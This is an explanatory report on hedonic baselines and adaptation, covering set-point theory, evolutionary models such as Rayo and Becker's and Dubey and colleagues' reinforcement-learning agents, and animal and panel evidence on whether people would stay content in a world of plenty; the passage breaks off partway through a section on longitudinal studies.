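# Hedonic baselines, and whether people could stay content in a world of plenty without growing bored

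## The question and the terms it depends on

A hedonic baseline is the level to which a person's feelings tend to return after good or bad events. Psychologists began to study the idea seriously in the 1970s, after two of them proposed that people adjust to wealth and misfortune much as the eye adjusts to light. If feelings always return to where they were, a society that grows richer, safer and healthier may not grow any happier. The idea also bears on an old doubt about utopias, which is whether people who had everything they needed would enjoy it or get used to it and grow bored.

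Suppose a woman moves from a damp two-room flat to a dry house with a garden, and injures her back the same month. For some weeks the garden delights her every morning. A year later she hardly notices it, and when she thinks about the house at all, she compares it with her sister's bigger one. Her back still hurts when she gets out of bed. If her story is typical, curing everybody's back pain would add a lot of lasting happiness and giving everybody a better house only a little.

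### What people report when they say how happy they are

The word "happy" covers several things. The woman's *hedonic level* is how pleasant or unpleasant her feelings are on the whole. Her *contentment* is how far she thinks her life meets her standards and aspirations. Her *life satisfaction* is her overall rating of her life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Is Happiness Relative?*, the Dutch sociologist Veenhoven (1991) treats hedonic level and contentment as information that people use to rate their lives. The two can differ, and he points out that somebody who has all they want but still feels depressed most of the time will not call themselves happy.

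Survey data show the same separation. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, compared people of different ages in Australia and in 42 countries. Over one stretch of the life span, pleasant and unpleasant feelings both declined with age, while satisfaction with work and home rose. Among individual Australians, the correlation between earlier and later scores over eight years was 0.48 for unpleasant feelings and 0.23 for pleasant ones, so a person's baseline may be more stable for unpleasant feelings than for pleasant ones.

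Happiness ratings are also hard to compare because people may use the same scale differently. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) describes a hypothetical survey in which quadriplegics and people without a disability both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100. The two groups may feel equally happy. But the quadriplegics may be rating themselves against other quadriplegics, or against their despair just after the injury, or they may now give a high number to a feeling they would once have rated as middling. This is *rescaling*, a change in what the points of the scale mean to the person answering without a matching change in feeling, and it can produce the same questionnaire answers as recovery.

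*Hedonic adaptation*, in the strict sense, happens when a lasting change in circumstances produces a feeling that then fades. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) separate this outcome from the processes behind it, which they think psychologists have modelled too closely on the senses, as when people stop noticing a smell. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, a person who can no longer walk may adapt without any loss of sensitivity, by taking up Scrabble in place of tennis.

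Even when a feeling does weaken, it can do so because a person's reference point shifts or because they become desensitised. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the difference with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell, who is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. If his reference point shifts and seven feet comes to feel neutral, he is happier but also keener to get the larger cell. If he becomes desensitised instead, he suffers less but also cares less about the extra two feet. In a world of plenty, people with shifted reference points would go on wanting things, while desensitised people would be jaded and closer to torpor, a state in which people strive for little and little happens.

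### From lifted weights to the treadmill

The treadmill idea grew out of the work of the American psychologist Harry Helson. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces Helson's theory from its origin as an account of colour vision to its use in psychology and then economics. Helson proposed that past experience sets a person's *adaptation level*, the level of a stimulus that feels neutral, and that people judge stimuli against it. Someone used to lifting light boxes finds a medium box heavy, but after a week of lifting heavy boxes, they find the same box light.

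Frederick and Loewenstein set out a later version that gives recent experience more weight. Write X for how good circumstances are on a given day and AL for the adaptation level. Then

AL today = a × (X yesterday) + (1 − a) × (AL yesterday)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. In the simplest case the feeling is the difference X − AL. Their worked example sets a at 0.5 and follows one week of some good thing, such as the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells.

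| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level (AL) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling (X − AL) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A salesperson who makes five sales is pleased on Tuesday but disappointed on Friday, because sales were much higher on Wednesday. If sales then stay at five a day, the disappointment fades towards zero.

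In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended this scheme from weights and lights to money, prestige and pleasure in general, in a chapter called *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018), they held that people compare each new experience with their own past, with other areas of their lives and with what the people around them have. This last comparison is especially powerful, so a pay rise can disappoint if colleagues still earn more. Every gain raises the level that feels neutral, so the pleasure fades and only a further gain will bring it back. Brickman and Campbell called this the *hedonic treadmill*, and the name now refers to the hypothesis that adaptation cancels nearly all lasting gains and losses in happiness. They drew some odd conclusions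 from it, including that the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood, and that the way to escape the treadmill is to stop making evaluative judgements altogether.

Brickman and Campbell reasoned by analogy from how people judge weights to how they judge their whole lives. Veenhoven complains that they never asked whether a person's attitude to life is likely to behave like a sensation, and he suspects they would have answered no.

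Set-point theory came later and rests on different evidence. In *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, Lykken and Tellegen (1996) gave a well-being questionnaire to several thousand middle-aged twins. Genetic differences accounted for 44 to 52 per cent of the variation in their scores, while income, education, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3 per cent. By retesting smaller groups after four and a half and ten years, they estimated that the part of well-being that persists from one test to the next is about 80 per cent heritable. They concluded that each person has a happiness set point, and "set point" has since become another name for the baseline.

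In both theories feelings return to a baseline, but the theories differ on where that baseline is and why people return to it. In the treadmill theory everyone returns to neutral, because their standards adjust to their circumstances. In set-point theory each person returns to their own level because of their temperament. The treadmill theory was wrong about neutrality. Diener and colleagues report that pleasant feelings outweighed unpleasant ones in about three quarters of the samples in one review, and that 80 per cent of respondents to a recent World Values Survey called themselves very or quite happy.

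We cannot infer from the figure of 80 per cent heritability how much a change in circumstances could achieve. Luhmann and Intelisano explain that heritability depends on how much people's surroundings differ. When surroundings are more alike, genes account for a larger share of the remaining variation, even if their effects are unchanged. A study of twins from one society is therefore weak evidence about how they would all fare in a very different one. Identical twins also differ from each other in well-being, which suggests a range of possible levels for each person more than a single fixed point.

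### The theory that happiness is relative

Veenhoven gathers the treadmill and its older relatives, which go back to the Stoics, into what he calls the theory that happiness is relative. By "happiness" he means life satisfaction. He reduces the theory to three postulates:

- Happiness results from comparing life as it is with standards of how life should be.
- These standards adjust, rising when life improves and falling when it gets worse.
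- The standards are arbitrary, in that they need not match anything a good life really requires.

Four predictions follow. Happiness should not depend on the real quality of life. Improvements and setbacks should affect it only briefly. People should be happier after hard times, which leave them with low standards. And on average people should feel neutral about their lives, since good and bad periods cancel out.

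Veenhoven judges all four predictions false. The prediction about neutrality fails for the reason Diener and colleagues give. The prediction about hardship had some support from a well-known study of American children of the Great Depression, in which those who remembered the most hardship ended up happiest in middle age. But the participants had charted their past happiness from memory, a method that Veenhoven thinks exaggerates contrasts. He contrasts it with a survey in Israel in which Holocaust survivors rated their lives at 5.6 on a ten-point scale and other Israelis of the same age at 6.5. If a terrible past only lowered people's standards, the survivors should have scored higher. Atrocity also affects people in many other ways, so the survivors may still have gained something from the contrast with their past, but not enough to outweigh those other effects.

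He argues that the theory wrongly treats happiness and contentment as the same thing. Contentment does come largely from comparison, and so does satisfaction with particular things such as income and housing, which fits the example of the woman whose sister has a bigger house. But he argues that hedonic level depends mainly on meeting innate needs for food, shelter, safety, company, stimulation and some control over events. Everyone has these needs because people require these things to function, and the needs do not adjust. A person who gives up food and company sets off the "automatic alarms of hunger and loneliness", which habituation can at best dim. Needs are also not insatiable, because satisfying them beyond the minimum brings less and less pleasure.

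This argument could become circular, because one can call anything a need once people have failed to get used to it. Veenhoven's definition guards against this by tying needs to functioning and survival, which a researcher could check without asking anyone how they feel. He has weaker evidence that hedonic level is less relative than contentment. He says that major life events affect measures of feeling somewhat more strongly than ratings of life satisfaction. An American study of 963 workers who had divorced, lost a spouse or done neither fits that description. But a study of 184 adults in Melbourne, which he also tabulates, found a larger effect on life satisfaction (0.24) than on feelings (0.17). The distinction between contentment and hedonic level is sound and worth keeping whether or not the two differ in this way.

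### What "absolute" could mean

Some goods and harms are presumably absolute rather than relative, but writers who call them absolute may mean any of three things. A harm may be *comparison-free*, meaning that it feels bad whatever other people have and whatever the sufferer had before or expected. As Veenhoven writes, "We are no less hungry if our neighbours are equally hungry." A harm may be *lasting*, meaning that the feeling does not fade while the cause persists. Or it may *signal a need*, something people require to function.

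A harm can be called "absolute" because it hurts without any comparison, because it lasts, or because it signals a present need. Hunger does all three, which makes the meanings easy to confuse. A foul smell is unpleasant without any comparison, yet it fades within minutes. Low rank hurts only by comparison but can hurt for decades. Back pain sometimes outlives the injury that caused it, and may then be lasting and comparison-free without signalling a present need. The argument about plenty depends on whether a harm is comparison-free and lasting, so "absolute" is a fair name for harms that are both, whether or not they also signal a need.

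Frederick and Loewenstein represent this by adding a constant c, so the feeling becomes c + (X − AL). They note that some experiences, such as eating pizza, are pleasant even when they are only average. For the house, c may be close to zero. If it is zero and the move takes the woman's housing from 3 to 5, with a at 0.5, her pleasure runs 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards zero. For the back, suppose that c is −2. The comparison term shrinks as before, but she stays at −2 for as long as the pain lasts. If a surgeon then cures her, her delight will fade as she gets used to painless mornings, but she will have gained those two points permanently. The constant only describes a failure to adapt, and finding out whether chronic pain has such a constant requires following people who are in pain.

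### The argument about plenty

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from adaptation to a bored utopia comes to four premises:

1. Natural selection made happiness a measure of success against a moving standard.
2. So gains that are familiar, or that everybody shares, soon stop raising it.
3. Pain and isolation are exceptions that go on hurting, so ending them is a lasting gain.
4. A world without need removes challenge, and so brings boredom.

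The claim about natural selection rests on evolutionary models in which a moving standard helps an organism choose well. The claim about familiar and shared gains combines two mechanisms, getting used to things and comparing oneself with others. Its best-known support is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, although economic growth does not seem to raise average happiness. Both claims are ambiguous unless "happiness" is specified as either hedonic level or contentment. If only contentment follows a moving standard, people in a rich world might be dissatisfied with their houses and still feel good.

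Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged and failing to be. *Utopic Nightmares*, a forum essay, traces the worry about boredom partly to fiction, where perfect worlds make dull stories because writers need challenges for their characters. But the characters in a story that bores readers might still be enjoying their lives. The claim that people would grow bored is also in tension with the rest of the argument. If people get used to almost everything, they ought to get used to an absence of challenge. Anyone who accepts both claims has to treat boredom as another exception, a discomfort that persists as pain is supposed to. Veenhoven's list of needs, which includes stimulation and control, offers one way to defend that position.

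In this report, a *post-scarcity* world is one in which health care and material goods are abundant for everyone without human labour. Abundant health care would not guarantee perfect health, because some illnesses might still have no treatment. Plenty would not by itself change anyone's brain, so people would start with their present baselines. Some goods would also stay limited however much machines produced. The clearest example is rank, which is a *positional good*, meaning that its worth depends on having more of it than others. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. To the extent that happiness depends on rank, one person's gain is another's loss, even in a post-scarcity world.

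Other people's affection is limited in a different way. Nobody has to lose a friend for somebody else to gain one, but friendship takes time and attention, and the other person has to want it. A world that produced enough food to end hunger would not end isolation, the lack of contact with others, by producing more goods. If isolation is one of the harms that never fade, isolated people would keep suffering from it even with plenty of goods.

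## Why natural selection would favour happiness that returns to a baseline

Feelings affect survival and reproduction mainly through what they lead an organism to do. If a hunter-gatherer's pleasure in finding fruit drew her towards better trees, she probably left more descendants than a neighbour whose pleasure did not. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker used this idea to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. They asked which relation between success and happiness would produce the best choices in creatures whose emotions have limited strength and who cannot detect small differences in how they expect to feel. They concluded that happiness should depend on success relative to a standard, and that the standard should move as a person's prospects change.

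### How Rayo and Becker's model works

In their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker use the example of someone gathering fruit. She looks at her surroundings, including where the fruit and the dangers are, and picks an action, such as climbing a particular tree. The amount of fruit she brings home, y, is the average yield of that action plus or minus some luck, and her resulting happiness is V(y). She chooses between actions by comparing the happiness she expects from each, averaged over the luck. Fruit stands for anything that helped our ancestors reproduce, which presumably included health, sex, wealth and the well-being of friends and kin.

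Natural selection could not have built the right choice of tree into a woman gathering food, because the right tree changes from day to day and only someone there can see which one it is. It could only shape how the results of her choice feel to her.

The model has two limits. Happiness must stay between 0 and 1, because bodies can produce emotions only up to a certain strength. And if two actions differ in expected happiness by no more than a small threshold ε, the woman cannot tell which is better and picks one at random. Neither limit would matter alone. If emotions were unlimited, V could rise so steeply that she would feel every difference, and if she could detect any difference, however small, even a nearly flat V would rank the actions correctly. With both limits, a V that is steep in one place has to be flat elsewhere, so it matters where the steep part lies. Rayo and Becker compare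 this with the pupil of the eye, which opens in the dark, making small differences in brightness visible again.

The best shape for V comes from a short calculation. Write f(y | best) for the probability density of output after the best action and f(y | worse) for the density after a slightly worse one. The gap in expected happiness between the two actions is

∫ V(y) × [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy

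and the larger this gap is, the easier it is to tell the actions apart. The bracket is positive for amounts of fruit that are more likely after the best action, and negative for amounts that are more likely after the worse one. So V should equal 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. If luck follows a bell curve, the two densities cross only once, and V is a step. The woman is as unhappy as she can be below the crossing and as happy as she can be above it. The step is her reference point. As ε shrinks towards zero, the only actions she still confuses with the best one are nearly as good, and the step moves to the amount that the best action yields on average.

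A sales manager has the same problem if she can see sales but not effort, and can pay a bonus only up to some limit. She does best to pay the maximum bonus to anyone who reaches a target and nothing to anyone who falls short.

### A worked example

Suppose luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the woman can't notice differences in happiness smaller than 0.05. One tree yields 10 fruit a day on average and another yields 9. If her happiness is V = y/100, where y is the number of fruit she gets, her expected happiness is 0.10 from the first tree and 0.09 from the second. She can't notice a difference of 0.01, so she picks a tree at random and averages half a fruit a day less than if she always chose the better tree.

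With a step at 9.5, she easily tells the trees apart. She gathers at least 9.5 fruit on 69 per cent of days at the better tree and 31 per cent at the worse one, so her expected happiness is 0.69 or 0.31. If the yields then rise to 20 and 19, either tree gives her more than 9.5 fruit practically every day, so the old step becomes useless and has to move to 19.5.

| Average yields | Happiness function | Expected happiness, better tree | Expected happiness, worse tree | Difference |
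|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | V = y/100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 and 9 | Step at 9.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 20 and 19 | Step at 9.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 and 19 | Step at 19.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Once the step has moved, the woman's expected happiness at the better tree is 0.69 again, although she has twice as much fruit. The step's position has to be close to right but need not be exact. With yields of 20 and 19, she can still tell the trees apart if the step is two fruit too low, but not if it is three too low.

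The step is only the simplest case, and real people don't swing between bliss and despair over one piece of fruit. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker drop the limits of 0 and 1. They suppose instead that one level of happiness, V0, is best for the body, perhaps because it uses the least energy, and that larger departures from it do more harm. If the harm grows with the square of the departure, the best V is a straight line, and her feeling differs from V0 by exactly y minus the reference point, the same difference that Helson's followers used for adaptation. If the harm grows with a higher power, V becomes S-shaped, and as the power increases the S approaches a step. In an earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004), they had reached the same step by assuming that happiness has to motivate taxing effort.

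### Where habits and envy come from

The best reference point is a forecast of how well the woman will do if she chooses well, so it should use any information that makes it more accurate. Suppose the fertility of her area drifts, so that each day's fertility is the previous day's plus a random change. The best forecast of today's harvest is then yesterday's harvest. She is happy if she does better than yesterday, and a lasting improvement pleases her for only one day. If earlier harvests also help to predict today's, the reference point becomes a weighted average of past harvests and she adapts more slowly. The previous section's formula for the adaptation level is also such an average, though Rayo and Becker derive theirs from a forecasting problem.

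When the reference point is a good forecast, only luck makes her happy or unhappy. Good and bad luck are equally likely, so as the threshold approaches zero, her expected happiness in every period approaches one half, however rich or poor she has become.

Steady improvement affects happiness differently depending on whether people compare their lives with what they are used to or with what they expect. Suppose the salesperson from the earlier example, whose speed of adaptation is 0.5, makes one more sale each day than the day before. The adaptation level settles two sales behind, so the salesperson feels +2 for as long as the growth lasts. But if the reference point were the best forecast, it would include the expected growth, and the growth would bring no pleasure. Similarly, Rayo and Becker suggest that taxes that made people's incomes rise over their lives might make them happier if their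 standards depend on past income, but perhaps not if their standards depend on what they expect. In a world of plenty, endless growth would keep people pleased only if their standards lagged behind it.

Comparison with other people comes from the same forecasting problem. If a drought halves everybody's harvest, a small harvest says little about whether the woman chose well, but a harvest smaller than her neighbours' says a good deal. When fertility drifts and neighbours also share good and bad seasons, the best reference point is

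own harvest yesterday + (neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday)

Suppose everyone has been gathering 10 fruit a day. If the woman's harvest alone rises to 14 and stays there, she is 4 above her reference point on the first day and level with it on the second. If her neighbours' harvests rise to 14 and hers stays at 10, she is 4 below on the first day and level again on the second, so she gets used to their success as well as her own. Rayo and Becker give the example of a man who is bothered less by a neighbour who has always been richer than by one who has just overtaken him.

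If everyone's harvest rises to 14 together, the reference point rises to 14 at the same moment, so nobody feels any pleasure, even on the first day. This is an extreme version of the claim that shared gains do not make people happier, and it requires people to know at once how everyone else has done.

### Why people would not see it coming

The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people who imagine moving to California expect its weather to make them happier, but that Californians are no happier than other Americans. Robson and Samuelson (2010) start from this finding in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*. They distinguish *decision utility*, the happiness a person anticipates when choosing, from *experienced utility*, the happiness they feel afterwards, and ask why natural selection would let the two differ.

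The model keeps Rayo and Becker's two limits but has two periods, and the choice in the first affects prospects in the second. After the first period, the reference point moves to suit the remaining choices. In one version, the agent's expected happiness in the second period is one half whatever they did in the first. Someone who foresaw this would have no reason to choose well in the first period, so natural selection would favour people who do not foresee how they will adapt.

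One of their examples shows how foreseeing adaptation would reduce an agent's fitness. An agent invests an amount x between 0 and 1, which lowers fitness by x² at once and later raises it by 2x. Suppose the early loss also carries over in full to the second period, as a spell of hunger might leave a person weak. The total effect on fitness is then 2x − 2x², which is highest, at 0.5, when x is one half. An agent who does not expect to adapt chooses this amount. An agent who does expect to adapt ignores the early loss, because their standards will have adjusted to it by the second period, and considers only the 2x. They therefore invest everything, and the total effect is 0, the same as if they had invested nothing.

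If Robson and Samuelson are right, a woman's confidence that a garden will make her happy helps motivate her to work for it but is poor evidence of how she will feel once she has it. In their model, people also exaggerate how bad they will feel after bad outcomes. So we should not give much weight to someone's certainty that a world of plenty would be blissful or unbearably dull.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

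Rayo and Becker's fruit gatherer already knows how much each tree yields on average. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested whether standards also help an agent that has to find this out. Their agent was a computer program that used reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. It moved around a walled 7-by-7 grid. One square held food, worth 1 point for each step it spent there. Two squares held poison, worth −1, two more were traps that were hard to leave, and the rest were worth nothing.

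The researchers scored each agent only on its points, but they let it learn from a different quantity:

reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points the agent has just received, and the first term is the objective one. In the expectation term, Q is the agent's estimate of what its action is worth, which it updates with experience. This term therefore resembles the prediction errors that some researchers link to mood. In the comparison term, ρ is an aspiration level that Dubey and colleagues chose. They treat the whole sum as the agent's happiness at that moment, but admit that this blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it. The weights lie between 0 and 1. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of them on 100 versions of the grid and reported the best agent of each type.

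| Terms in the reward | Average score, food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Average score, food moves (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The comparison-only agent did well in the first task because it explored. Its aspiration level was 0.9, so each empty square it visited fell short of that level and dropped in value below zero. Squares it had not tried still had their starting value of zero, so it went to those next and soon found the food. The objective-only agent got nothing from empty squares, so it had no reason to prefer new ones to old ones. It wandered until it found the food by chance.

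The gap between 2,097 and 1,322 is evidence that having a standard helps, but not that the standard should move. The winning agent's aspiration level stayed at 0.9 for its whole life. Expectation, the term that does adapt, added little on its own in this task.

Adaptation was more useful when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Dubey and colleagues show why with a row of four squares. An objective-only agent that sits on the food for long enough comes to value that square at 100 points, because the value includes many future meals. When the food disappears, this estimate falls slowly, and the agent stays put in the meantime. An agent with expectations and aspirations values the same square at only about 1, so it soon looks elsewhere.

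Adaptation also helped when food was scarce. On a 13 by 13 grid where the agent reappeared at a random place after each meal, the agent that used comparison alone scored 103, and the one that also used expectation scored 130. In a simpler version that returned the agent to its starting point after each meal, the comparison-only agent began to avoid the food. It had passed through the empty squares near the start so often that it valued them very negatively, and eating meant going back there. The expectation term prevented this by rewarding the agent when a square it expected to be terrible was merely empty, which let its estimate of the square recover. Getting used to bad conditions thus stopped pessimism from building up.

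Aspirations that were too high also hurt performance. If hardly anything meets the agent's standard, it assigns a strongly negative value to every square it tries and learns a poor route. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, by contrast, gets a reward of 0.1 from every empty square, so it is satisfied wherever it goes and will most likely never find the food. The agents with the highest scores tended to be moderately unhappy.

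In further tasks, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. When all ten were good and nearly equal, aspirations made almost no difference to the score (4,786 with a fixed aspiration level and 4,792 with none), but agents with aspirations were less happy throughout. When the payoffs kept drifting, the best-performing agent raised its aspiration level at every step. It earned 34,609 points, against 32,220 for the objective-only agent, but its happiness fell steadily. A design that selection might favour can therefore produce a long decline in happiness instead of a stable baseline.

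The agent that is satisfied everywhere does badly only because there is food somewhere else. If every square held food, it would lose nothing by being content. A world of plenty is more like the case with ten good and nearly equal options, where aspirations made the agent dissatisfied without improving its choices.

### What animals do when rewards change

Animal experiments partly test these ideas. In 1928 Elliott switched rats from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. As *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* recounts, these rats then ran through a maze more slowly than rats that had only ever had seeds. Crespi later found the same effect on a runway when he reduced the amount of food. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast. It looks like disappointment, and many researchers interpret it as an unpleasant emotion, although others dispute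 that.

*Why animals compare the present with the past*, from the University of Bristol, describes a model that John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston published in 2013. The model explains the slow running without reference to feelings. The animal does not know how its environment changes, so it uses the past as a guide. An animal used to rich conditions has reason to treat a bad spell as temporary and save its energy until things improve. An animal that has known only poor conditions has to keep working. The model also predicts that after conditions improve, animals used to poor conditions work harder than animals that have been well off all along.

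In Rayo and Becker's model, the past changes how an outcome feels, whereas in McNamara and colleagues' model, it changes what the animal should expect next. Both models predict that animals will respond differently to the same reward depending on their history. The rat experiments therefore support the idea that past conditions matter, but they cannot show that the rats' happiness has a moving reference point.

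The evidence for contrast effects is also uneven. The Bristol account reports that experiments have found the reverse effect in a range of animals, but *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* describes the effect as often elusive. Experiments could miss a real effect because an animal already running as fast as it can cannot show extra enthusiasm, and because animals may hesitate over unfamiliar food even when it is better.

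These explanations do not account for why some species lack negative contrast. *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs* lists studies that found it in rats, mice, sheep, fallow deer, two marsupials, dogs and starlings, and studies that did not find it in pigeons, toads, turtles and goldfish. Honeybees do show it. If a moving standard were useful to every animal that forages, we would expect a more regular pattern across species, though some of the failures to find contrast may be due to how the researchers ran the tests.

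### Whether adaptation did evolve this way

The best design may also depend on the environment. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, simulated populations of 400 foraging agents that differed in how outcomes affected their happiness and how their happiness affected their behaviour. The agents did not learn. At the end of each generation, the half that had foraged best passed on their traits. After about 40 generations, the mix of traits began to settle.

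When food was scarce, agents did better if they relied more on longer-term well-being than on momentary pleasure and had a long memory for past feelings. When food was abundant, agents that relied on momentary pleasure did better. Gao and Edelman say in their abstract that comparison with neighbours does more harm when food is scarce, but their results show the opposite. Agents that gave comparison a weight of 0.8 beat agents that gave it 0.2 when food was scarce, and lost to them when food was abundant. So comparison may have been more useful to people who were often hungry than to people who were not. Gao and Edelman acknowledge that this result depends on how they set the rest of the model.

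All these models show that adaptation could have evolved because it was useful, but it is harder to show that it did. Rayo and Becker began with habits and envy, which psychologists had already documented, and looked for a problem that such traits would solve. Robson and Samuelson did the same with people's failure to foresee adaptation. Because they built their models to explain these facts, the models' success in explaining them is only modest evidence that the models are correct.

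In different models, limits on perception, the need to save effort, the need to explore and uncertainty about the future all favour some sensitivity to the past or to a standard, so the general conclusion does not depend on one unusual assumption. But this also means we cannot tell from adaptation in people which of these pressures produced it, or whether any of them did. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that adaptation may also protect people from the effects of extreme emotional states. Adaptation could also be a by-product of the way nerve cells work, since sensory systems adapt to almost any steady stimulus.

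Some independent evidence supports the models' assumptions. Robson and Samuelson cite an experiment in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres responded more as electrical stimulation increased, until further increases made no difference. That supports the idea that pleasure has an upper limit. They also cite evidence that the primate brain represents rewards relative to one another. Both findings fit the models, but neither shows that people with moving standards once had more children than people without them. To show that directly, researchers would need to find inherited differences in how fast people adapt and link them to the number of surviving descendants, ideally in conditions like those of our ancestors. Rayo and Becker study only the end point of evolution in that ancestral environment, and they warn that people may be badly adapted to the modern one.

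A more testable prediction is that, if the reference point is a forecast, people should adapt quickly to changes that usually last and slowly to changes that usually reverse. Rayo and Becker treat all success as a single quantity in their model, but they suggest that later work could explain why people adapt to some goods more than others.

The model fits awkwardly with the claim that pain and isolation are exceptions. Suppose the standard is what a person could achieve by acting well. A woman with a thorn in her foot could pull it out, so her standard is a foot without a thorn, and the pain bothers her until she acts. But if she has an incurable back injury, the best she can achieve includes the pain, so her standard should fall and her happiness should return to its baseline. The same applies to a man on an island with no way of reaching other people. If incurable pain and inescapable isolation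 do go on hurting, natural selection must have shaped our responses to them differently from our response to fruit. Perhaps ancestral pain nearly always called for some action, such as resting a limb, so people who got used to it came to harm. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

The argument about plenty first assumed that natural selection made happiness a measure of success against a moving standard. The models make this a reasonable hypothesis about feelings that guide repeated choices under changing conditions, but they do not support extending it to every feeling. They also cannot replace studies of what people get used to.

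### Why the baseline could be pleasant or unpleasant

Even if happiness returns to a baseline for the reasons Rayo and Becker give, the baseline need not be neutral. The numbers 0 and 1 in their model are only labels for the lowest and highest feelings a body can produce. Suppose the scale runs from −10, which is agony, to 0, which is neutral. With the step at 9.5, the fruit gatherer's expected happiness is then −3.1 at the better tree and −6.9 at the worse one. If the scale runs from 5 to 15, so that even the worst feeling is pleasant, the figures are 11.9 and 8.1. The difference between the trees is 3.8 on both scales, so she makes the same choices and gathers the same amount of fruit, as long as the smallest difference she can detect is also the same on both.

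In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, too, an agent can be made happier without changing its behaviour, although their best agents were often unhappy. Suppose a comparison-only agent receives 1 more in every reward, and its initial value for each untried action is raised by 100. With the discount rate they used, an extra reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth exactly 100, so the additions cancel out and the agent behaves as before. But its reward in an empty square is now positive, so by their definition it is happy.

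Most people report more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones, as Diener and colleagues found, but the evolutionary models allow this without explaining it. Rayo and Becker's appendix includes a preferred level of happiness, V0, defined as the level at which the body uses the least energy. That level might feel pleasant, flat or slightly gloomy. Gao and Edelman's results depended on the environment. When there was only food to find, selection favoured agents whose long-term well-being rose more after improvements than it fell after setbacks, a pattern Gao and Edelman compare with the mildly positive mood of most people. When 70 per cent of the items on the map were poison, selection favoured the opposite pattern.

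Robson and Samuelson add that conscious beings have no compelling reason to aim at the fitness that guided their evolution. Natural selection would have kept a miserable baseline as readily as a happy one if both led to the same behaviour. A woman who was mildly content on an ordinary day would have climbed the same trees and raised as many children as one who was mildly miserable, provided that good and bad harvests moved their feelings equally and their moods had no other effect on their lives. A baseline that selection favoured is therefore not necessarily a good one to have, though whether anyone could safely raise it is a separate question.

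## Which changes in life people get used to

The belief that people get used to almost anything owes much of its fame to one small study. In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. As Luhmann and Intelisano recount, the winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than both groups, but their average was still above the midpoint of the scale, higher than the researchers had expected.

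The accident victims were much less happy than the controls, by about 0.75 standard deviations according to a recalculation by Diener and colleagues. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average control was happier than about 77 per cent of the victims. Oswald and Powdthavee (2005), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, complain that other writers often misquote the study as showing that paraplegics are as happy as everybody else and that winning a lottery makes no difference. The winners scored somewhat higher than the controls, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. With 22 people in each group, researchers have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The prizes could therefore have made the winners a good deal happier without Brickman's team detecting it.

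The main problem is that the researchers questioned each person only after the event, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Lucas, Clark and colleagues point out in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003) that people with spinal injuries may have been young, athletic and unusually happy before their accidents. Suppose they averaged 8 out of 10 before and average 6 now, while the controls average 7. The comparison suggests a loss of one point when the real loss is two. It also cannot show whether the injured people fell below 6 and then recovered, or have been at 6 ever since the accident. Most of the evidence that Frederick and Loewenstein could review in 1999 had the same weakness.

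### Following the same people for years

Researchers need to question the same people before and after an event to see whether they adapt to it. Since 1984 the German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed members of the same households every year and asked them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Many of them have since married, divorced or lost a partner.

Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of these interviews, covering more than 24,000 people. On average, people's happiness changed with marriage or widowhood and then moved back towards its earlier level. The boost from marriage was gone within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Widowed people took about eight years to return almost to their earlier level.

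Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), applied one method to six events, using 20 years of the panel's West German interviews. In outline, they estimated

life satisfaction = the person's own usual level + effects of other circumstances + effect of the time since the event

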